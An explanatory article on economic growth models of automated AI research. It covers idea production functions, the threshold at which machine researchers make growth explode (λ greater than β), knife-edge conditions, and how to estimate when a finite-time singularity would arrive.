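# When automated research makes growth explode: conditions, estimates and limits

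## What growth models say about ideas, and what counts as a singularity

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. For the richest countries, the main fact to explain is how steady growth has been. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). Growth is explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In some models the rate rises so fast that output, or the capability of machines, passes every finite level before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

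These models have drawn interest because machines might do research. In standard growth theory, people make the discoveries, so slow population growth limits research. Software that could do research would loosen that limit, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine clever enough to design better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI-agent running time for every human workday in its research organisation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite that figure and warn that it measures activity, not effective research labour. In a model with machine researchers, whether growth explodes, settles down or fades depends largely on a few numbers in the equation for new ideas.

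### Output, inputs and ideas

Output, Y, is the total value of what an economy makes in a year. Capital, K, is the stock of machines, buildings and other equipment, and labour, L, is the work that people do. The level of ideas, A, covers designs, methods, software and scientific knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer A from how much output the same machines and workers yield. A common way of combining the four is

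Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where α is the capital share, historically about one third in developed countries according to the survey by Trammell and Korinek (2020), *Economic growth under transformative AI*. With α at one third, 10 per cent more capital raises output by only about 3 per cent if nothing else changes.

The exponents on capital and labour add up to one because a second identical factory, staffed with an identical workforce, should double output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Only the factory and the workforce have to be duplicated, since both factories can use the same blueprint.

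Goods like the blueprint are nonrival: one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this property and later received a Nobel Prize for it. His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles its yearly output from 2 million megabytes of storage to 4 million. If the firm had also spent 20,000 hours on the design instead of 10,000, it could have made 30-megabyte drives in the same two factories, for a yearly output of 6 million megabytes. Doubling every input would then have tripled output. This more-than-proportional increase is called increasing returns, and here it comes entirely from the design.

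In the equation above, doubling K and L doubles Y, and doubling A as well quadruples it. (Romer's firm triples its output instead of quadrupling it because doubling the design hours made the drive only 50% better.) Jones points out that giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. He concludes that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, so more people looking for ideas can make everyone richer.

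### The equation for new ideas

What remains is to say where A comes from. Most of the work on automated research starts from a version of the equation that Jones proposed in 1995, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the level of ideas rises. R is research input, which for the moment means the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of ideas, g, which is usually the easier quantity to think about:

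g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much the flow of ideas grows when more people do research at the same time. With λ at 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the flow of ideas. With λ at 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because some of them duplicate each other's work or race for the same patent, which economists call stepping on toes. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only as far as a problem splits into different useful tasks that people can do at once and then combine. Most authors keep λ at or below 1, though Trammell and Korinek allow for values above it, where researchers make one another more productive.

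The other exponent, β, describes how past progress affects further progress. If β is 3.1, each doubling of the level of ideas divides the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 2^3.1, or about 8.6. The usual comparison is to a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Jones reports estimates of β from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, with about 3 for the American economy as a whole. A claim about ideas in general may therefore not apply to a particular technology.

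Many papers instead write the exponent on A as φ, where φ = 1 − β, so β = 3.1 is the same as φ = −2.1. When φ is 0.5, β is also 0.5, and a fixed group of researchers achieves slower and slower proportional growth. Readers can miss this because a φ of 0.5 also means that past discoveries help researchers make the next absolute gain in A, which sounds like ideas are getting easier to find.

When β is exactly zero, A drops out of the growth-rate equation and a constant research effort produces constant exponential growth forever, which is called fully endogenous growth. But the number of researchers has risen enormously while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. If β were zero and λ positive, growth should have sped up. Jones takes this as evidence that β is positive, which makes growth semi-endogenous, meaning that it can last only if research input keeps growing.

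### How human researchers keep growth going

How fast can it last? Let the number of researchers grow at a steady rate n. For g to stay constant, the product R^λ A^(−β) has to stay constant too. The first factor grows at the rate λn, while the second shrinks at the rate βg. They cancel when λn = βg, which gives

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and researchers growing at 4 per cent a year, ideas grow at 4/3.1, or about 1.3 per cent a year. This path is stable. If A rises above it, new ideas become harder to find and growth slows until the number of researchers catches up. Income per person grows faster than ideas because a richer economy also builds more capital. Dividing the growth rate of ideas by 1 − α accounts for this, so with α at one third, income per person grows at about 1.9 per cent a year.

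That is close to the American record, but a research workforce cannot grow at 4 per cent a year indefinitely if the population grows more slowly. Jones attributes only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue for ever. If n fell to 1 per cent, the same formula would give idea growth of about 0.3 per cent a year.

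With no growth in researchers at all, the equation has a simple solution. A^β rises in a straight line, as one can also read off the integral in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the growth rate at time t is

g(t) = g₀/(1 + βg₀t)

where g₀ is the rate at the start. An economy that began at the 1.3 per cent of the example and then stopped adding researchers would see idea growth halve in 25 years and fall to a fifth of its starting value in a century. A never stops rising, and the model has no ceiling. It just takes longer and longer to get anywhere.

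### Four paths, and how a curve reaches infinity

Once machines do the research, human population no longer determines R. Better technology means more or better researchers, so R rises with A. In the simplest models, the speed of progress then depends only on A, and the path of growth depends on how strong that relationship is. The table shows four cases, where A₀ is the starting level of A, β and ε are positive, and time is measured in units that make the equation's constant factor equal to 1.

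| Path | Equation | Solution | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | dA/dt = A^(1−β) | A = (A₀^β + βt)^(1/β) | Falls towards zero |
| Exponential | dA/dt = A | A = A₀ e^t | Constant |
| Accelerating without a singularity | dA/dt = A log A, with A₀ above 1 | A = A₀^(e^t) | Rises without limit, finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = A^(1+ε) | A = (A₀^(−ε) − εt)^(−1/ε) | Passes every finite level before t = 1/(εA₀^ε) |

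The hyperbolic case takes only a few lines to solve. Divide both sides by A^(1+ε) and integrate over time. The result is

A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − εt

The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date T = 1/(εA₀^ε). But A^(−ε) can approach zero only if A grows beyond all bounds, so A has passed every finite level by then. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the same solution, with φ in place of ε. With a constant c in front of the original equation the date becomes 1/(εcA₀^ε). Since cA₀^ε is just the growth rate at the start, this is the same as

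T = 1/(εg₀)

which is the handiest form, because it needs only today's growth rate and one exponent.

A quantity can double infinitely many times before a fixed date if the doubling times shrink fast enough. Trammell and Korinek explain this with the case ε = 1, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes one year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and the total never exceeds two years. For other positive values of ε, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and the sum is still finite. In the third row of the table, starting from A = 2, the successive doubling times are roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit before any fixed date.

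Li and colleagues work through an example in which ε = 0.39 and software initially improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, which puts the singularity 16.65 months away. They sensibly offer this as an illustration of the formula, not a forecast, since halving ε would push the date out to 33 months. The date is even more sensitive to ε when growth is slower. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year with ε = 0.1 is on a hyperbolic path, but its singularity is 500 years away.

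So the shape of a growth path does not determine how quickly anything happens. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even if automation only sped up AI research tenfold and left the curve's shape unchanged, a decade of progress would arrive every year, with many of the same dangers.

### Type I and Type II explosions

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two meanings of "singularity". In a Type I explosion (third row of the table), growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at every date. In a Type II explosion (fourth row), output becomes infinite in finite time.

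Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines do all the work of making goods, so that output is Y = AK. Ignoring wear and tear on the machines, output grows at the rate of technical progress plus sA, where s is the share of output that people invest. If A grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of output rises exponentially. The later edition of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), gives the example of robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. There is no date at which their number becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues' next example is Type II, in which machines also take over the search for ideas. Ideas then help produce the capital that produces more ideas, and if φ is above zero, this feedback is strong enough to cause a true singularity.

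Writers, including economists, do not always say which type they mean. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction author and mathematician Vernor Vinge as predicting Type II, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gives a date around 2045, as expecting Type I. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, uses "explosive" for any growth faster than exponential, which covers both types. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion as a sustained proportional rise in the growth rate, which in its model happens under exactly the same conditions as a finite-time singularity.

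That coincidence comes from the equation. When the speed of progress is A raised to a constant power, any power above 1 gives a singularity, so growth can't be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Other equations allow growth between the two, which is one of Ord's objections to relying on an exact exponent. In his example, an AI system's measured intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the result would be a Type I explosion, with no singularity at any date, though somebody used to the standard model would call the growth hyperbolic. A few months of rising growth rates are evidence of acceleration, but they aren't enough to show which type it is.

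### What modellers take the singularity to mean

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects infinite output. Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics seems to rule out both infinite output and exponential growth that lasts forever. They think growth could resemble one of these paths for a period, until land, energy or some other limit that now matters little begins to constrain it. Li and colleagues report that Alan Chan and others, in a September 2026 working paper, also treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model often marks the point where a neglected effect must take over.

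A growth model can be useful even if it eventually fails. Bacteria populations grow exponentially until they run short of food, so an exponential describes their early growth well even though the full curve is S-shaped. Ord argues that a hyperbola could be useful in the same way. It might fit only for a short time, but if the ceiling on capability is high enough, capability could grow by many orders of magnitude in that time.

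The equation does not determine how long before T it will fail. Li and colleagues open their paper with an example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since, so the hyperbola stopped fitting about half a century before that date.

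## Choosing an equation for new ideas that does not depend on one exact exponent

Whether an equation for new ideas gives steady growth depends on the exponent on A. In the best-known early model, that exponent has to take one exact value. Romer's equation of 1990 is the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at exactly 0, or φ at exactly 1:

dA/dt = δRA

Dividing by A leaves g = δR, so constant research gives constant growth. Models by Grossman and Helpman and by Aghion and Howitt give the same result in a slightly different way. Jones's survey *Growth and Ideas* explains that each researcher in those models produces a constant number of ideas, but the ideas get bigger because each raises productivity by a fixed proportion.

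Part of the equation's appeal was that policy could permanently raise the growth rate. A subsidy that moves more people into research would do this by raising R. But if β is even slightly above zero, the subsidy speeds up growth only temporarily. Income ends up higher than it would have been, but growth returns to λn/β, which the subsidy does not change.

Even with β at zero, growth is steady only if the number of researchers stays constant. If R grows by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate g does too, doubling about every 70 years. Trammell and Korinek point out that this can produce a Type I explosion in output, provided the technology that makes capital more productive also improves. When φ is above 1, a constant number of researchers is enough for a Type II explosion. The formula λn/(1 − φ) then gives a meaningless negative growth rate, because the steady path it describes doesn't exist.

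### How long a near miss looks like steady growth

Suppose research input is constant and ideas are growing at 2 per cent a year. Let ε = φ − 1 when φ is above 1, and β = 1 − φ when φ is below 1. The formulas from the previous section then give these growth rates.

| φ | Growth after 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Diverges | – | – | Singularity after 100 years |
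| 1.05 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% | Singularity after 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | Constant for ever |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% | Halves in 1,000 years and keeps falling |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | Halves in 100 years and keeps falling |

Only one row gives steady growth, and it requires dA/dt to be exactly proportional to A. Economists call a requirement this exact a knife-edge condition, and they call the objection to this one the linearity critique.

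But an observer would struggle to tell the middle three rows apart after a century. By then, ideas would be at 8.2 times their starting level with φ at 1.05, 7.4 times with φ at 1 and 6.7 times with φ at 0.95. Real growth data are far too noisy to reveal differences this small. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, looked for a trend in the American growth rate between 1880 and 1987. His 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.25 percentage points per decade to a rise of 0.28. With constant research, a φ of 1.05 would raise the growth rate by only about 0.02 points per decade over the first century.

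Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, made a similar complaint about capital. Some models of the 1980s assumed that output was proportional to capital, broadly defined to include skills and sometimes knowledge. Their authors knew that slightly diminishing returns would bring growth to an end. Solow pointed out that slightly increasing returns were just as damaging. He raised the exponent on capital from 1 to 1.05, so that 20 per cent more capital yields a little over 21 per cent more output, and noted that such a small departure might be undetectable. If a country invests a tenth of its output, and its capital is worth about one year's output, its output then becomes infinite in about 200 years. (That is sooner than the 1,000 years in the table because capital in his example starts out growing at 10 per cent a year.)

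An explosion a million years away would be of no concern, but in Solow's example it would take an exponent of about 1.00001 to delay it that long, and nobody could distinguish that from 1. Solow wrote that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to count on exactly constant returns. He was more hopeful about models of research like Romer's, but the algebra is the same, with the stock of ideas, A, in place of capital, K.

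This is a good argument against expecting the equation to hold forever, but a weaker one against using it for a century. If research input were constant, any φ between 0.95 and 1.05 would give nearly the same results over that period. Jones acknowledges that the economics of φ = 0.95 and φ = 1 "cannot be that different". But research input has been far from constant, which is stronger evidence against Romer's equation.

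### More researchers, but no faster growth

Jones's 1995 paper begins with an imaginary economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880, then extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 per cent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent a year before 1929 and 1.75 per cent afterwards. Jones uses this stability to test growth models. If a model makes the long-run growth rate depend on some variable, either that variable must have shown no large lasting change, or something else must have happened to cancel its effect.

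Growth has not risen with the number of researchers. In France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States together, that number rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. According to Romer's equation, growth should have risen eightfold too, from about 2 per cent a year to about 16. Even with λ at 0.5, it should have nearly tripled. But American growth averaged 2.2 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.7 per cent after 1970.

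The same evidence is hard to reconcile with values of β just above zero. Jones says that nothing in the evidence necessarily rules out φ = 0.95 (β = 0.05). But if λ were 1, that β would have offset very little of the increase in researchers, and growth would have risen about sevenfold. To keep growth steady at 2 per cent with β at 0.05, λ would have to be about 0.02, so that doubling the number of researchers added only about 1.4 per cent to the flow of new ideas. Unless extra researchers add almost nothing to that flow, β has to be well above zero or the equation needs another term.

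### Spreading research over more products

Several economists chose to add another term. In 1998 and 1999, Young, Peretto, Howitt, and Dinopoulos and Thompson published models that keep Romer's equation for each product but let the number of products grow. Jones's survey gives a simplified version. Let the number of products be L^κ, where L is the population, and let a share s of the population do research. Each product then has sL^(1−κ) researchers working on it, so

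g = δsL^(1−κ)

If κ is exactly 1, L drops out of the equation. A population eight times as large has eight times as many researchers, but they work on eight times as many products, so each product improves no faster. A larger share of people in research still raises growth permanently, the feature of Romer's model that these economists wanted to keep.

How well this fits the evidence depends on how one measures research. The number of researchers grew much faster than total employment, so s rose and growth should have sped up. Spending data fit the theory better, because most of the rise in total American research spending as a share of GDP came before 1960. But that share trends clearly upward if one leaves out defence and space. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, cites later tests by Ha and Howitt and by Madsen that favour this family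 of models. He regards the models' exact assumptions as at least approximately realistic.

But they require both κ and the exponent on A within each product line to be exactly 1. With κ at 0.9, a tenfold increase in population raises the growth rate of ideas by 26 per cent, so the original problem returns in a milder form. With κ above 1, the number of products grows faster than the population, so the number of researchers per product shrinks and a larger research share no longer raises growth permanently. Jones adds that population growth matters even when κ is exactly 1, because a growing variety of products itself raises income per person.

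Machine researchers would raise a different problem for κ. In this simplified model, the number of products follows the human population. If machines multiplied the research workforce while the population stayed about the same, research per product would rise and growth would speed up. To prevent that, the number of products would have to grow as fast as the number of machine researchers, and there is little historical evidence about whether it would.

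### Growiec's theorem

Semi-endogenous growth still depends on an exact exponent, in the equation for population. Any β above zero gives steady growth at the rate λn/β, but only if n is constant, which requires the population to follow dL/dt = nL, where the exponent on L is exactly 1. If the exponent were 1.05, a population initially growing at 1 per cent a year would become infinite in 2,000 years. If it were 0.95, the population growth rate would gradually fall toward zero, and so would the growth rate of ideas.

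In other work, Jones defended this assumption by saying that people naturally reproduce in proportion to their number. Solow replied that birth rates probably depend on the size of the population, and that environmental and social factors can produce S-shaped curves. The assumption remains common. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, assume a constant rate of population growth and find that this rate and the exponents in their equations determine long-run growth. In their model, innovation can swing between high and low instead of settling down if past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find and old knowledge also becomes obsolete. They describe the parameter values that produce this behaviour as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate.

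Growiec shows that no model can avoid the problem entirely, because any model that reproduces a growth pattern the modeller specifies in advance must satisfy at least one knife-edge condition. He calls a condition knife-edge if an arbitrarily small change to a model that satisfies it can break it. His theorem covers any sufficiently smooth pattern, whether exponential, S-shaped or something else.

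Suppose the chosen path is a solution of a model written as a set of differential equations. If you add a nonzero constant to one of the equations, however small, the path no longer satisfies that equation. So every model that produces the path has neighbours, as close as you like, that do not.

He also proves that a model with unlimited growth can change its long-run behaviour completely if one adds a suitable small term. Start with ideas that grow at 2 per cent a year from A = 1, and add a term in A²:

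dA/dt = 0.02A + cA²

With c at 0.0001, the new term raises initial growth only from 2 per cent to 2.01 per cent, but it produces a singularity after about 265 years. With c at −0.0001, A never rises above 200. In both cases the added term has little effect at first but comes to dominate as A grows.

This weakens the linearity critique as an objection to Romer in particular, because any model of exactly steady growth needs an exact assumption somewhere, whether about ideas, products or population. The remaining question is which assumption is closest to being true, and the data on researchers count heavily against β = 0. For automated research, it also matters that the theorem applies only to a path whose exact shape the modeller has chosen in advance. A claim that growth will explode, without specifying the curve, can hold over a range of parameter values.

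### With machine researchers, exponential growth becomes the exact case

Suppose that AI systems do the research and that research input is proportional to the level of ideas, R = cA. Romer's equation becomes

dA/dt = δcA²

This is the hyperbolic path with ε = 1. If the stock of ideas initially grew by 2 per cent a year, the singularity would come in 50 years. Stepping on toes would only delay it. With β at zero, the exponent on A is 1 + λ, so any positive λ eventually gives a singularity, and λ = 0.5 gives one in 100 years. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the choice of equation, so a forecast that reaches a singularity in this way is only as reliable as the assumption that ideas don't get harder to find. Human research gives little support for that assumption.

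With β above zero, the same substitution gives

dA/dt = δc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth now explodes whenever λ is greater than β (r is above 1) and fades whenever λ is smaller. It is exponential only if the two are exactly equal. With λ at 1, every β from 0 up to 1 leads to an explosion and every β above 1 leads to fading growth. Small errors in either parameter therefore don't change the outcome unless the two are close together. Someone who predicts an explosion from this equation has to show that λ is larger than β, but does not have to defend one exact value.

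If λ and β are close, growth may still look exponential for a long time, and how long depends on how fast the technology is improving. With an exponent of 1.05, growth that starts at 2 per cent a year takes 1,000 years to reach a singularity. Software that starts out improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, the rate in Li and colleagues' illustration, takes about 11 years. A small difference from an exponent of 1 that an economist could ignore in a model of the whole economy might therefore matter a great deal in a model of AI research.

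This bears on the philosopher David Thorstad's argument about who has the burden of proof. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the idea that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. It treats weaker claims about the economy separately. To show how strong the idea is, Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He calls this kind of growth extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before one looks at the specific evidence. He therefore argues that its defenders need very strong evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

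The equation gives no reason to treat acceleration as a freak case, since only exponential growth requires an exact parameter value. Growth has also accelerated before. Jones describes thousands of years with almost no sustained growth in income per person, followed by a rapid rise after the Industrial Revolution. But a wide range of parameter values is not necessarily a likely one. Fading growth also occurs across a range of values, and Thorstad gives evidence for it. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too. The size of the range also doesn't show how long the equation will hold. The claim Thorstad disputes requires acceleration to continue through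 many orders of magnitude, so his demand for very strong evidence is reasonable. The more modest claim that growth would speed up for a time once machines did the research needs good evidence that λ is greater than β and that no bottleneck immediately limits growth.

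## Adding AI researchers and finding the threshold for explosive growth

In the simplest model of automated research, AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. This is artificial, but it shows whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues use a model of this kind in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used a similar model.

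### How better software adds researchers

Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers, and let A measure how much research the software gets out of each unit of it. The number of effective researchers is then

R = C·A

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or a piece of one. AI models that worked on a set of research tasks for up to eight hours, about a human working day, produced 500,000 tokens on average. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as current systems. If better software halved the computing power needed for a day's work, the same chips could run 40 million.

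This is the substitution from the previous section, with computing power as the constant, so the idea production function again becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate is

g = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the chips run twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. So growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. This condition does not depend on C, so a company with a hundred times as many chips would start out improving its software faster but face the same threshold.

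Ord notes that two computer scientists, Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, had earlier made the same substitution for hardware, with AI researchers speeding up the improvement of the computers they run on.

### Why copying researchers is not enough

Once one AI system can do research, a company can run millions of copies. This large increase in R would speed up research, but a single increase raises the growth rate only once. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement in software has to add researchers faster than it uses up the easy ideas.

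Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. Every later doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, but takes more papers than the one before.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | If papers needed triple each time | If papers needed rise by half each time |
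|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

If each doubling of the researcher population requires three times as many papers as the last, the population never stops growing, but each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the one before. If each doubling requires only 50 per cent more papers than the last, it takes three quarters as long, and the model reaches a singularity after eight months. In both cases, copying is unlimited and ideas get harder to find.

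Exactly twice as many papers each time would give exponential growth. That would be an odd coincidence, but Forethought suggests that people might bring it about by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns as COVID rates rose and fell.

In the toy model, each researcher works at the same speed regardless of how many others there are, so λ is 1. Tripling the number of papers needed corresponds to a β of about 1.58, and raising it by half corresponds to about 0.58. If λ were 0.5, doubling the researchers would increase the flow of useful papers by only 41 per cent, less than the 50 per cent rise in the number needed, so growth would slow even in the table's explosive case.

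Machine research could have a lower or a higher λ than human research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copies of one model have similar biases. He suggests that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But copies can share code and experimental results without years of training, and he expects that developers will eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams.

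Trammell also doubts that λ stays constant. A constant λ means that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. As a counterexample, he says that no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, often one after another. He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on at once. The ceiling rises as people or machines find better ways to divide and coordinate the work.

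If this ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the threshold is still λ greater than β. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion on fixed computing power. He says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling would rise.

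### When the singularity comes

If λ is greater than β, software follows the hyperbolic path with ε equal to λ − β, so the singularity comes at

T = 1/((λ − β)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate of software at the start. The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth explodes, but their difference determines when. Li and colleagues write the difference as β(r − 1), which makes it easy to see that r alone cannot give a date.

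The table shows three cases in which software starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 1 a year. If that rate stayed constant, software would double about every eight months.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Software after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1,024 | – | After 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 315 | About 1 million | After 20 years |
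| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 | None |

The top two rows have the same r, but halving both λ and β halves their difference and doubles the wait. In the bottom row software follows

A = (1 + 0.1t)^10

so its growth rate falls by half in the first ten years and keeps falling.

After one year, the best software in the three cases is only about 11 per cent ahead of the worst, even though one case reaches a singularity nine years later and another never does. Growth that fades can still be very fast, so an r below 1 would give little comfort to someone worried about what AI could do within a year. In the bottom row, software still improves a thousandfold in a decade. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

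The starting growth rate matters as much as the exponents. Doubling the computing power multiplies g₀ by 2^λ, which in the top row would bring the singularity forward from 10 years to 6.6. (If companies also keep adding chips, the model needs another feedback loop, in which, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, higher output finances further research.)

Chan and colleagues calculate the timing using a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. They assume the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

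With the same assumptions the singularity comes after 19 months, only two months later. (The 16.65 months that Li and colleagues calculate from the same parameters is shorter because they use 4.5 months to set the growth rate at the start. The first doubling then takes a little less than 4.5 months, since growth is already speeding up.) The closeness of the two dates follows from the shape of the hyperbola. The growth rate at time t is

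g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/T)

so it has doubled halfway to the singularity and is ten times its starting value when 90 per cent of the time has passed. If the equation stopped holding once growth was ten times faster, only the last tenth of the forecast would be lost. That makes the tenfold speed-up a more useful prediction than the singularity, though it needs the same λ and β.

Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months is arguably cautious, because that rate comes from a recent period when people still did much of the research. If millions of AI researchers took over, the growth rate would probably jump before the feedback loop had any effect. Forethought's rough guess is that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month and the exponents stayed the same, the singularity would come after about four months instead of 19.

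### Two meanings of r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both numbers are above 1 when λ is greater than β and below 1 when λ is less than β, so a reader who confuses them will still reach the same conclusion about whether growth explodes.

Mistaking the ratio for the exponent can greatly change the predicted date of a singularity. For λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 but the exponent is only 1.05, so a reader who confused them would expect a singularity after 5 years instead of 20. The two numbers nearly coincide when β is close to 1, and both are about 1.39 with the values that Chan and colleagues use. The mistake makes no difference there, so it could go unnoticed until somebody repeated it for a technology with a different β.

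### Self-improving intelligence and the limits of search

Aghion and colleagues have their own version of the feedback loop, in which an AI system improves its intelligence instead of multiplying its copies. They divide all tasks into cognitive and physical ones and give each group its own level of productivity. An AI working on itself raises its cognitive productivity according to

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^(1+ε)

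This is the hyperbolic equation again, so intelligence reaches a singularity if ε is above zero.

What would happen to the rest of the economy is less clear. Physical tasks such as moving goods are essential to most production, so Aghion and colleagues think that unlimited intelligence might have only a modest direct effect on output. It could have a larger effect by speeding up research on the physical tasks themselves. They write this as

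dA_phys/dt = A_cog^γ F(K, L)

where F depends on capital and labour and γ measures how much intelligence helps. They conclude that physical productivity explodes too if γ is above zero.

That claim is too strong. If capital and labour stay fixed, an explosion in machine intelligence produces one in the economy only if γ is at least as large as ε. Suppose ε is 1 and γ is 0.5, and intelligence starts at 1, so that it becomes infinite at t = 1. Physical progress also becomes infinitely fast at that point, but it speeds up so late that the total gain by t = 1 is only twice what the starting level of intelligence would have achieved in the same time. Aghion and colleagues do mention that the link could also fail if physical productivity has a fixed maximum.

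They also raise an objection to the intelligence explosion itself, under the heading "search limits". In their simplest equation λ is 1, so ε equals 1 − β and growth explodes only if β is below 1. β measures how much harder each discovery makes the next one to find. If it is above 1, self-improvement slows down even when machines do every task. They note that much of the evidence suggests innovation is getting harder.

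Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on why research is getting harder. Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that researchers face a growing burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it, and one person can master only so much. An AI system might escape much of this burden if it could take in a far larger share of what is known. Trammell also points out that a new copy of an AI system can start with everything existing copies know, while each new human has to study for years.

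The other explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first, which economists call fishing out. A better researcher may search faster, but this "would not change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it. Thorstad's argument that machines would face the same difficulties as people is therefore strong if the cause is fishing out, but weak if it is the burden of knowledge.

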